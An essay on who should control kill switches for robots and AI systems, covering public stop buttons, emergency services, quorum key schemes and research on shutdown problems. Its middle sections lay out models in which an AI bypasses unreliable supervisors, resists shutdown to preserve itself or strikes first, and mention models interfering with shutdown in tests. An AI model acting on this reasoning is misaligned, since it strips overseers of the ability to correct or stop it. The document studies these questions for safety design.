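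If each card stopped only one robot, the same 50 people would cause 50 small interruptions. Requiring the cardholder to stand beside the robot would also limit a determined attacker. Someone who reached a new robot every five minutes for eight hours could stop 96 of them. If each stop lasted ten minutes, the public would lose 16 hours of robot work. If the same person could stop a fleet of 100,000 robots at once with a remote signal, the public would lose about 16,700 hours in a single ten-minute halt.

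| Limit on the card | Misuse it reduces | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| It stops one robot at a time | One person halting a whole fleet | A bystander cannot stop several robots that are causing harm together |
| The holder must be beside the robot | Remote and automated attacks | Nobody can stop the robot from a safe distance |
| The robot logs the holder's identity | Anonymous pranks | Some people may hesitate to help, and the log records where they were |
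| The stop ends after a short pause | Long outages from a single press | A dangerous robot may start again before anyone has inspected it |

The last limit conflicts with the ISO rule that a machine stays off until a person resets it. A short pause makes sense for a robot carrying urgent medicines along a corridor, if its operator can extend the stop, but it would be dangerous for a robot that has crushed someone's hand. Even with these limits, some robots would be unsuitable for a public switch. A stranger who mistakenly stopped a surgical robot during an operation could kill the patient.

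Cards also weaken the argument about capture. The real power lies with whoever manages the list, as with the laboratory's stop cards, and a government could cancel everyone's card just before sending robots to break up a protest. Cards would exclude children, foreign visitors and anyone who had left their card at home.

If a switch stops only one robot and works only at close range, requiring a card adds little except a log of its use. Perez recommends requiring manufacturers to fit any physical equipment that an AI agent controls with a clearly marked manual control. Anyone present could use it to start a safe stop, without credentials or technical knowledge. This seems better than a citizen's card for most robots that work around the public.

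### Police, firefighters and driverless cars

Driverless cars are a harder case, because a stop can endanger the people inside. A car that halts in a fast lane may cause a collision, and one that halts on a dark street leaves its passenger with whoever stopped it. Members of the public can already stop these cars. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The following year, a passenger there reported that men had blocked her robotaxi and harassed her while it was stopped.

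Emergency workers have a better claim to a switch. In January 2023 San Francisco firefighters had to smash a window of a driverless Cruise car to stop it from running over their hoses. California requires driverless-car companies to give the emergency services a plan that explains how to tell whether a car is driving itself and how to turn that mode off. Since July 2026 the state has also required an emergency telephone line and a voice link from each car to a remote operator. When emergency officials tell a company to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The officials have the authority to give that order, but they still depend on the company's staff and software to move the cars.

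Restricting the power to emergency workers greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse it. The United States has fewer than two million police officers and firefighters, compared with more than 260 million adults. Emergency workers also have training, carry identification and can lose their jobs for misconduct. However, an officer who can stop any car can detain whoever is inside it, so each use should leave a record and require a reason. Emergency workers also have to reach the scene before they can act, and at Davis station nobody called them for 18 minutes. Their powers should therefore replace a public button only where a stop is unsafe, and add to it everywhere else.

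### Polls, courts, petitions and lay panels

Most Democrats and Republicans want an off-switch for AI, but polls reveal little about who they think should hold it. *The AI Safety Majority*, an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful systems. In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Overseeing an industry is different from holding a switch, and citizens were not among the reported answers. Still, no option got more than 28 per cent, so a law that gave one of them sole control would start without majority support. Fox News (2026) later reported that voters saw big technology companies as a greater threat to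 the country than government.

When a system is too large for a public button, citizens can ask an institution to act. A court can order a stop, but only if someone knows about the harm and can afford to sue. Lawsuits may also be slow. A dispute over whether the company hiQ could collect data from LinkedIn lasted more than five years. A claimant can get an urgent temporary order much sooner, but copies of a harmful image may spread even faster.

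Under the American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, someone who appears in an intimate image published without their consent can require a platform to remove it within 48 hours, without suing. The request covers only that image and known identical copies, so a mistaken request does limited damage. Lawmakers could similarly let people demand a quick halt to an AI agent's use of their own accounts or data.

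Most other rights of this kind are weaker. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who suspects a breach may complain to a national authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. From January 2027, Colorado will let people ask for human review of some adverse automated decisions, where review is commercially reasonable. Human review suits someone refused a loan, who wants a different decision and doesn't need the bank's model shut down. But it does nothing about a model that makes the same error in thousands of cases, unless somebody collects the complaints and notices the pattern.

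Twelve American states have laws on companion chatbots, but none requires a company to end a dangerous conversation. A failed California bill would have stopped a chatbot from replying after a user showed a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The moderator would have worked for the company, so outsiders would have had no say in the decision.

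Petitions can show that many people share a concern. A European Citizens' Initiative needs a million signatures, with minimum numbers from at least seven countries. The European Commission then has six months to answer, but it does not have to do what the petition asks. A petition about a running AI system would be more useful if fewer signatures were needed to make a regulator examine the evidence and publish a reasoned decision within days. Organisers could still flood the regulator with weak cases, so signatures should never trigger an automatic shutdown.

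A panel of randomly chosen citizens could weigh evidence more carefully than petitioners can. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 members of the public and a chair spent five weekends on abortion law before making recommendations. That is far too slow for an emergency, but a panel could decide in advance how much disruption the public should accept to avoid a given danger, which is a question about values as much as engineering. After a shutdown, it could also hear from the developer, the people harmed and the hospitals that rely on the model before advising whether to restart it. Giving panel members shares of a shutdown key would be a form of joint control.

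## The case for letting the AI system decide

The practical reason for giving an AI system some say over its own switch is that it is always present when it acts and can react faster than an engineer, an official or a bystander. But "letting the AI decide" could mean that the system may shut itself down, that it may refuse a shutdown ordered by somebody else, or that its interests count when people decide. Accepting one of these claims doesn't require accepting the others. For example, a bus driver who feels faint may pull over without asking anyone, but may not ignore a police officer's signal to stop.

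### A system that shuts itself down

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2018 that a big red button comes too late, because people try to use it only after the system has failed, when it may already be resisting shutdown. They proposed a component that constantly tests the system in simulated situations to look for bad decisions before the system makes them in the real world. The component would be hidden from the system, so the system could not learn to behave well only when tested. In this design the machine stops itself, but the part that evaluates decisions is separate from the part that makes them. OpenAI's planned autonomous shutdown would presumably have a similar separation between a model and its monitor.

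In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes leaving the decision to the system under suspicion. The proposal responds to the familiar worry that almost any goal gives a system a reason to prevent its own shutdown. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, cannot fetch it once it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Conitzer therefore suggests making shutdown the system's main goal, and useful work a second goal that it pursues only if it cannot shut down.

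The system runs inside two sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, one within the other. The developers make the inner sandbox weak enough that any ability that would worry them is enough to break out of it, and they put a simple, fast shutdown button just outside it. They make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. The system keeps working while it is too weak to escape the inner sandbox, but if it starts to become dangerous, it breaks out, presses the button and shuts down.

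Each dangerous ability needs its own way out of the inner sandbox. Developers who fear a system that can manipulate people could set puzzles about what other people are thinking, which are easier than real manipulation, and have the sandbox open when the system solves one. Developers who fear unrestricted access to the web could set up a public web page and have the sandbox open as soon as anyone visits it. As Conitzer describes it, any visit would count, so a stranger who found the address could also shut the system down. A real version would need to check who was visiting, as a card reader checks a card.

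The main advantage of letting the AI system decide is that it has no reason to hide its abilities. Developers set tripwires that raise an alarm when a model does something dangerous, but a model whose goals depend on staying on has reason to avoid them. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, partly because they would make good tripwires.

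Such a system might still shut down in a harmful way. It might blow up the world, build other AI systems to make sure it stayed off, or spend months rearranging things to improve its chances. It might also frighten people into pressing the button for it, although Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem. Conitzer would make a quick and graceful exit part of the goal, but concedes that this is hard to specify precisely.

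Conitzer sets out four conditions under which developers would never create a dangerous system:

1. Any system with a dangerous ability could already have escaped the inner sandbox at a lower level of ability.
2. Developers test a system at that lower level before they try anything stronger.
3. That system escapes and presses the button at once.
4. Developers then stop building stronger systems.

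The last condition is the weakest, because it depends on people who have just lost a product. They can get it back by strengthening the inner sandbox a little and restarting the system. If they do this repeatedly, the system needs more ability each time to reach the button, until it is dangerous before it can reach it. Conitzer fears that competing developers would do this. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June 2026, which suggests that the fear is reasonable. Even if the AI system had the authority to shut itself down, safety would still depend on whoever could restart it.

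A self-stopping system can also stop at a bad time. Suppose hospitals come to rely on a system that has failed to escape for years, and then it finds a way out and stops. Restoring an earlier version might not help, because if the escape depended on a newly published discovery, the earlier version could use it too. Conitzer recommends puzzles that a system solves either immediately or never. Even so, self-stopping seems a better safeguard for a new model in a laboratory than for one already in wide use.

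### The off-switch game

A system that may refuse a shutdown has much more power than one that may only stop itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine would have reason to accept being shut down. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take a planned action without asking, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

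Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A faultless human would allow the action when it was good and block it when it was bad, so the robot should wait for the human, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, mistakenly blocking good actions loses 6e on average and letting bad ones through loses 8e, so deferring is worth 6 − 14e. Deferring remains the best choice while e is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent, so the robot should defer even to a rather unreliable human. If its confidence that the action is good rises to 0.95, it should no longer defer to a human that unreliable.

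| The robot's choice | 60 per cent confident | 95 per cent confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless human | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 6 − 14e | 9.5 − 10.5e |
| Deferring is best while e is below | about 0.43 | about 0.095 |

The confident robot should defer only if the human is wrong less than about one time in ten. When the robots stop trusting the human, the unsure one switches itself off because that is its next-best choice, while the confident one acts without asking. A confident machine is therefore dangerous when it considers its supervisors unreliable.

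It also matters which mistakes the human makes. For the robot that is 95 per cent confident, deferring to someone who never blocks a good action but misses half the bad ones is worth 9, which still beats acting alone. If the person instead catches every bad action but blocks one good action in eight, deferring is worth only about 8.3, and the robot would do better to ignore them. A cautious supervisor causes more false stops than a relaxed one, which gives a confident robot more reason to bypass the switch.

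A robot is sometimes right to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But a robot that overestimates its own judgement will override competent adults too often. The 95 per cent in the table is the robot's own estimate. If the true figure is 60 per cent, the robot expects to gain 8.5 by acting but actually loses 2 on average.

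An overconfident machine is hard to correct, and one that is never sure is of little use, so designers want a machine whose confidence matches the evidence. If the human never makes mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether its action is good or bad, because the human's decision gives it information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

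All this generously assumes that the robot is trying to help the human, that the human has some idea what is good, and that the robot makes only one decision. The human is also the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn from elsewhere, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself whether to stop. Waiting does no harm in the game, but in an emergency someone might die during the delay. The game also has only one human, so it doesn't show whom a system should obey when a developer and a minister disagree.

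### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) drops the assumption that the machine is trying to please anyone. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent "prefers" an outcome here if it acts as though it wants that outcome, whether or not it has feelings.

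The first of Thornley's three theorems is that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. This holds if the agent meets some fairly mild conditions, such as thinking at least one step ahead and being indifferent to tampering in itself. Conitzer's system is deliberately designed to prefer the press, which is why its button has to be so easy to reach.

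The second theorem shows why it is hard to build an agent that doesn't care about the button. Suppose an agent looks for facts, and each run is short or long and yields zero to five of them. Between runs of the same length, the agent prefers the one with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. There are 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, and at most 6 can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference, and so a reason to care when somebody presses the button.

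The third theorem concerns patience, or willingness to give up something now for more later. A useful agent needs some patience, because most worthwhile tasks take more than one step. But in some situations, a patient agent will also accept a loss now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. The fact-finder might spend a morning disabling its switch instead of looking for facts. Ensuring that an agent loses something by tampering may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

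These theorems show that a designer who wants to be sure an agent won't resist shutdown must build one that breaks at least one of the conditions. They don't prove that every capable system will resist. The obvious condition to break is indifference to tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could verify that a trained dislike of tampering was strong and general enough. Thornley is instead exploring agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would still prefer five facts to four in a short run, but would not choose a long run over a short one even if the long run offered more.

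Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the first theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to, because the command changes its preference. A request to shut down could similarly change an agent's behaviour. The request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also have a reason to respect the request itself.

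This is a good reply for a well-meaning agent, but it relies on the same assumptions as the off-switch game. The request gives the agent a reason to stop only if it cares what people want or thinks they know something it doesn't. An agent that is confident they are mistaken will learn little from the request. Thorstad is also mainly concerned with catastrophes that threaten humanity's survival or future, and finds it implausible, without further argument, that an agent would continue towards one after an urgent warning. But a hospital may need to stop an agent that is only filling its records with errors. The warning would then be milder, and the agent might think its work worth finishing. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

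Thorstad also objects that making agents neutral about how long they run makes them perform worse. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid while showing no preference for longer or shorter games. In some of these games, an agent can press a button to get more time. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a hundred, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects a hundred, while a fully neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5. The gap grows with the number of coins in the longer game. This is a serious loss if the system has to decide how long to work. The loss is smaller if an operator sets the length of each job, which is probably how an agent with a kill switch should work anyway.

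Neither the game nor the theorems support giving an AI system control over the relay that stops it, but both are compatible with letting it object. A scheduling agent might have data showing that a patient is halfway through an operation when an engineer across town is about to use the shutdown card. The system could show a warning and let the engineer decide. But a persuasive system might talk people out of a necessary stop. A short, fixed warning that cannot delay the controller would limit this risk, and the engineer could ignore it when seconds count.

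### Whether the system's own interests count

Apart from whether an AI system would make good decisions for people, some philosophers ask whether shutting it down could wrong the system itself. It could if the system is a moral patient, meaning something that matters for its own sake. Most of the debate focuses on sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. *Artificial Persons* (2026) draws instead on the political philosopher John Rawls, who described a person as someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. It argues that an AI system that felt nothing could in principle have both, and so count as a person in politics.

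If an AI system were a person, deleting it would seem much like killing. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that routinely deletes whole copies of an AI person called Emma while developing her. Destroying a person can be excusable in self-defence, but many of these copies are too confused to threaten anyone, and even the competent ones pose no immediate danger. On this view, a developer would need a much better reason to delete a model than freeing up disk space.

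In *Kill-Switch for AI or Humans?!*, James Hart (2015) argues from reciprocity that either both humans and AI systems should have kill switches or neither should. In his view, a switch that only humans control would make AI systems second-class citizens, and clever ones would eventually learn to remove it. Hart sees no reason to treat humans as the trustworthy side, because they have killed millions of people. He adds that the switches could immobilise whoever went wrong instead of killing them.

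But people already face something like an immobiliser. Police can arrest a dangerous person and courts can detain one, subject to rules about evidence and release. If AI systems turn out to be persons, reciprocity therefore seems to support giving them similar protections more than removing their switches.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach AI rights without relying on moral status. They consider an AI system that has goals its makers don't share, can plan, and is strong enough to do serious harm. Under current law its owner may switch it off or reprogram it at will, and has good commercial reasons to do so. The system therefore has a reason to strike first, and so do the humans who expect it to. The model assigns these illustrative payoffs:

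| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A human "attack" here includes shutting down or retraining the AI. Each side gets more by attacking whatever the other does, receiving 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if they had left each other alone. Threatening the AI with punishment would add little, because it already expects to be switched off.

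Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off without need would probably fail on its own. Suppose the law makes humans treat an obedient AI better, so that it gets 1,500 while they keep 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer using it to leaving it alone, so there is peace. For this to work, the AI must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, which requires a total above 4,000. If a one-sided attack in the original game yields only 3,999, no version of the right will keep the peace. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans would give something up every day by keeping it.

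Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans might, for example, offer computing power in return for a cancer cure. Each deal would leave both sides better off, and over time the gains from trade could far exceed what either side could seize in a fight. Courts would enforce the contracts, so people and AI systems could trust each other's promises. The argument does not depend on whether the AI feels anything.

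The argument depends on the payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a different model of the conflict could give different results. Trade could also make people slower to use a kill switch. That helps if the danger is imaginary, but if the danger is real, a company that depends on trade with an AI system would have the same reason to hesitate as a developer that depends on revenue from one.

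### A pause compared with a deletion

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks that granting AI systems rights would be a huge mistake, because people would no longer be allowed to shut them down. *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety* quotes this objection and answers that human rights law has always balanced one group's rights against another's. Under that approach, a right carries weight but can be outweighed.

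*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes the balance easier by distinguishing an off-switch, which preserves the system's state, from what it calls a kill switch, which deletes it. Engineers could in principle store many AI systems and restore them unharmed, which nobody can do with a person. Pausing a system therefore needs much less justification than deleting it. The difference matters most when the danger is only predicted, as it usually is when someone has to decide whether to use either switch.

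In the earlier example, a false stop does people 1 unit of harm, a missed stop does 99, and the threshold for stopping is 1 per cent. Being off may also harm the AI system, whether or not the danger is real. If a pause does it 0.1 units of harm, the threshold rises only to 1.1 per cent. If the stop deletes the system and does it 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 11 per cent. Someone who takes AI interests seriously can therefore still favour a quick pause, but should wait for stronger evidence before deleting the system.

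A system may also be less likely to resist a pause than a permanent shutdown. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* points out that a system's willingness to be switched off in the off-switch game depends on how bad it expects being off to be. In the worked example, suppose the robot also counts a loss to itself of c if a faultless human switches it off. A bad action would mean a loss of 20 for the human, so the robot should still defer as long as c is below 20, however confident it is. If it expected deletion and valued its survival at 25, it would judge bypassing the human to be the better choice. Making shutdown reversible could keep c low, provided the system expects it to be reversible.

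Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. The update lists possible harm to the models' welfare among the downsides of retirement.

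It is less clear how much preserving the weights helps the model. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on digital minds, supports the precedent but argues that the direct benefit is weaker and philosophically shakier than it first appears. The weights also leave out much of what distinguishes one running agent from another, such as its memory files and unfinished work. If the agent is what matters, its operator would have to save those too. Cutting the power suddenly, as a card-operated relay might, could destroy them.

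Keeping the weights is also dangerous, because somebody could steal them or restart the model. Storing them offline under guard would reduce this risk, but if the model is exceptionally dangerous, even a guarded copy might be too great a risk, and deleting it would be more like self-defence than routine housekeeping.

A pause that nobody ever has to end may be little better for the system than deletion. If the system's interests count, somebody should have to review the shutdown after a set time and give reasons for continuing it. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on final orders would protect developers in this way, and a similar rule could protect a system. The system's own testimony at such a review would be unreliable, because its developer can train it to plead for its life or to say that it doesn't mind. The developer would also be a poor representative, since it may want to restart the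 model for the revenue or get rid of it to save running costs.

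## The case for requiring several holders to act together

Even the best single holder of a kill switch can be bribed, threatened or wrong, and may be asleep when the alarm goes off. Issuing extra cards that each work alone helps when one holder is absent, but it doesn't prevent misuse. Requiring several holders to act together can reduce both risks, provided there are more holders than the number required to act.

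A rule that requires several holders to act together is called a quorum. It is written "k of n", meaning that at least k of the n credential holders must act before a command takes effect. The controller in the server hall could enforce a quorum by opening the relay only after k different cards on its list had signed the same stop command. It would also log who had signed.

### Splitting one key into shares

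Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, enforces a quorum by splitting a single key. A dealer hides the secret as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, then gives each holder a different point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret together. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number, so a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

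Take 7 as the secret, 3 as a randomly chosen slope and 11 as the prime:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

The first holder gets f(1) = 10. The second gets 2, the remainder when f(2) = 13 is divided by 11, and the third gets 5, the remainder from f(3) = 16. If the first two holders meet, they can find the slope by subtracting 10 from 2, which gives −8, or 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the first holder's 10 to get the value at x = 0, which is the secret, 7. The second and third holders find the same slope from 5 − 2 = 3 and subtract it twice from the second holder's 2 to get −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The first and third holders can recover the secret in a similar way.

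The first holder knows only the number 10. A secret of 0 would fit if the slope were 10, a secret of 1 would fit if the slope were 9, and so on through all 11 possibilities. Since the dealer picked the slope at random, each possible secret is as likely as before, and a thief who steals one share learns nothing about it. Real systems use primes with dozens of digits instead of 11. To require three shares, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, and each further share required adds one more power of x.

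With secret sharing, the holders combine their shares to rebuild the whole key on one machine, and whoever controls that machine could copy the key and act alone later. Requiring a set number of signatures avoids this because each card's private key stays on the card. That method seems better for a stop switch, while secret sharing suits a backup key that its holders hope never to need.

### How many of five should have to agree

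In a hypothetical group, five holders decide independently. When nothing is wrong, each votes to stop 2 per cent of the time. In an emergency, each fails to respond 20 per cent of the time.

| Rule | False stop | Missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| One holder acting alone | 2% | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.67% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | almost zero | 67% |

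If one vote is enough, the system avoids a false stop only when all five holders refrain, so the false-stop rate is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. It misses an emergency only when all five are absent, so the missed-stop rate is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent. If all five must vote, a single absence prevents the stop, so the missed-stop rate rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

Requiring two or three votes makes both needless shutdowns and failures to shut down in an emergency less likely than they are with a single holder, which is the best argument for joint control. Requiring four or five makes failures in an emergency more likely than with a single holder, so a higher threshold chosen as a precaution can leave people less safe.

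Requiring two votes gives the lowest expected loss unless the two average losses in the earlier formula, pM from carrying on and (1 − p)F from stopping, differ by a factor of about 14 or more. One vote is better if carrying on is that much worse, and three or more are better if stopping is. A laboratory testing a new model will often do best with one vote, and a hospital network could do best with three or more.

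### When every holder reads the same report

These figures assume that the holders make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half of each holder's wrong votes come from a faulty monitoring screen that all five watch. Each holder is still wrong 2 per cent of the time, but about 1 per cent of the time they are all wrong together. The false-stop rate for 3 of 5 rises from 0.008 per cent to about 1 per cent, and requiring all five votes would barely reduce it. Absences can coincide too. If a single paging service summons all the holders and fails one time in twenty, at least 5 per cent of emergencies will go unanswered under any of these rules.

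With AI, the holders will usually rely on the same evidence because, as Perez points out, banks and hospitals cannot inspect the models they use. A committee of a developer, a hospital and a regulator may therefore cast three votes based on one company's report. The model could also corrupt that report. Anthropic's scaling policy warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be good at obscuring evidence. The policy responds by requiring very high standards of evidence, which Perez considers a poor answer to that ability.

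Perez would change the EU's rules so that different parties get different evidence. Operators would see the developer's records of how it tested the system. They would report serious incidents to the authority and the developer at the same time, whereas the AI Act requires them to tell the developer first. If an operator presented credible evidence, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models and dispute the developer's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, but that access depends on contracts. Three holders with their own evidence could be more reliable than ten who all depend on the developer's.

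### Signatures that keep a system running

With run credentials, holders sign to keep a system running rather than to stop it. If k of n holders must sign, n − k + 1 refusals stop the system, because only k − 1 holders are left to sign. An absent holder has the same effect as one who refuses. The table uses the same five holders, each of whom misses 20 per cent of renewals.

| Signatures needed to run | Refusals that stop the system | Chance that absences alone stop it |
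|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 5.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 67% |

If an AI system needs every holder's signature to keep running, any one holder can shut it down without the others' agreement by withholding a signature. If the holders were governments and the system were the world's AI chips, any one government could shut down the other countries' chips.

Ansari describes two ideas for multi-country control. In the first, a chip's operating licence needs approval from all, or a majority, of a fixed group of governments. With five governments, one refusal would stop the chips if approval had to be unanimous, and three would stop them if a majority was enough. In the second, several independent jurisdictions would have to agree before anyone could disable a chip. If all five had to agree, any one government could keep the chips running, even if its own system was the danger.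 Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Negotiators would need to decide whether to count votes to stop or votes to continue before they argued about how many to require.

### One vote to stop, several to restart

The rules could let any one of the five holders stop the system but require three to restart it, since a restart can usually wait. A machine with an emergency stop needs a separate command to restart, and this rule would go further by requiring several people to agree. If any one holder could stop the system, only 0.03 per cent of emergencies would go unanswered. If each holder would wrongly approve a dangerous restart 2 per cent of the time, at least three of the five would do so together only 0.008 per cent of the time.

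The drawback is a false-stop rate of 9.6 per cent, and each false stop lasts longer because the restart is harder. Suppose an outage does 1 unit of harm per hour and a missed stop does 99 units in total. If one engineer can restart the system after an hour, stopping is worthwhile once the probability of danger reaches 1 per cent. If the restart has to wait two days for three holders to meet, a false stop does 48 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 48/147, or about 33 per cent. Holders will then either take the outage seriously and hesitate over dangers they should have stopped, or ignore it and do great damage.

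Letting one holder stop an AI system suits research models and training runs better than services that hospitals use. For those services, it would be safer to require two votes, or to let one holder stop the current version and move users to an earlier one while the holders meet. Any one-vote rule also needs protection against a holder who stops the AI again after every restart. It could require a second signature for a repeated stop unless there is new evidence.

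*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) develops a version of this requirement for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking.

1. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run by telling a designated colleague, who carries out the instruction.
2. Within the hour, the person who asked for the halt sends a written justification to the project's compliance and risk teams.
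3. If the threat is credible, a board of technical experts and a senior official hear of it within several more hours.
4. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people.
5. Before training resumes, the technical team has to present the board with an evidence-based argument that resuming is safe, and a supermajority of the board must agree.

Senior staff would take turns as the designated colleague and would have no contact with the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The President could also order a halt without anyone's agreement, but the order would have to go through the same colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection that could carry a remote signal.

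The obvious danger is sabotage by an employee who pretends to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but concludes that the most cautious policy is to let them impose one and require senior approval to extend it. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The plan's fourth and fifth steps could conflict, however, because training might resume before the board has voted if a manager declines to extend the pause. A rule that the run stays off until the vote would prevent this, but it would also let any employee stop training until the board can meet.

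### The internet's root key and nuclear weapons

Independent card holders have for years shared control of a private key that helps secure the internet's Domain Name System. The system turns website names into numerical addresses, and a chain of digital signatures starting from that key lets computers check that the answers are genuine. The key is held in tamper-resistant hardware. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware and stay while it is active. The officers come from separate organisations with no ties to the companies and institutions that run the system's root.

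The officers' cards stay in individual deposit boxes inside a safe, and each officer keeps the key to a box, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card and publishes it, so the PIN adds no secrecy. The protection comes from the locked rooms, the boxes and the witnesses.

A second group of seven people holds shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share. If each holder were independently unavailable 20 per cent of the time, a 3-of-7 rule would fail about 0.5 per cent of the time and a 5-of-7 rule about 15 per cent. Requiring five holders instead of three makes theft harder, and the greater risk of failure matters less for a backup than for a key in regular use.

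The officers' cards are run credentials. Each signature they authorise is valid for at most 21 days, so the operator needs a steady supply of new ones. Because three officers are enough, the ceremony would lack a quorum only if at least five of the seven refused.

The arrangement is slow. Ceremonies are usually held four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, and each produces signatures for the following three months. Under *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, which sets out the holders' duties, an emergency ceremony is expected about 48 to 72 hours after it is announced. That would be far too slow for halting an agent in the middle of an attack, but reasonable for deciding whether to restart a model.

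Nuclear weapons are the most common precedent in AI proposals. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together, so either can prevent the action by refusing. Permissive action links are locks on the weapons themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes them as requiring several authorised people to unlock a weapon for possible use. In the United States, these controls govern how people carry out a launch order, but only the President can decide to give one.

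Both precedents make it hard to start something dangerous, whereas a kill switch has to make it easy to stop. At the error rates given earlier, two holders who both had to act would fail to shut the system down in 36 per cent of emergencies. The nuclear rules are therefore a better model for restarting an AI system, or starting a risky training run, than for shutting a system down.

### Joint approval of training runs and chips

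Sastry and colleagues apply the nuclear principle of shared authorization to training runs. Modified chips would begin a very large run only after every party had signed a description of it. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body might hold these digital votes and vetoes. The researchers call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

If a run needed signatures from several parties, withholding one would prevent it from starting but would not stop it once under way, because a signature cannot be taken back. The arrangement would work as a kill switch only if the chips required new signatures at intervals, so that any party could halt the run by withholding one.

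Sastry and colleagues see two difficulties. A veto stops any single company from taking a huge risk on everyone's behalf, but it also gives each party great power over technical progress, and well-meant vetoes in other fields have blocked useful projects. The parties also need to know what they are approving, and a developer will not want to show its plans to a rival government. A zero-knowledge proof might help, because it can establish that a statement about the run is true without revealing the details.

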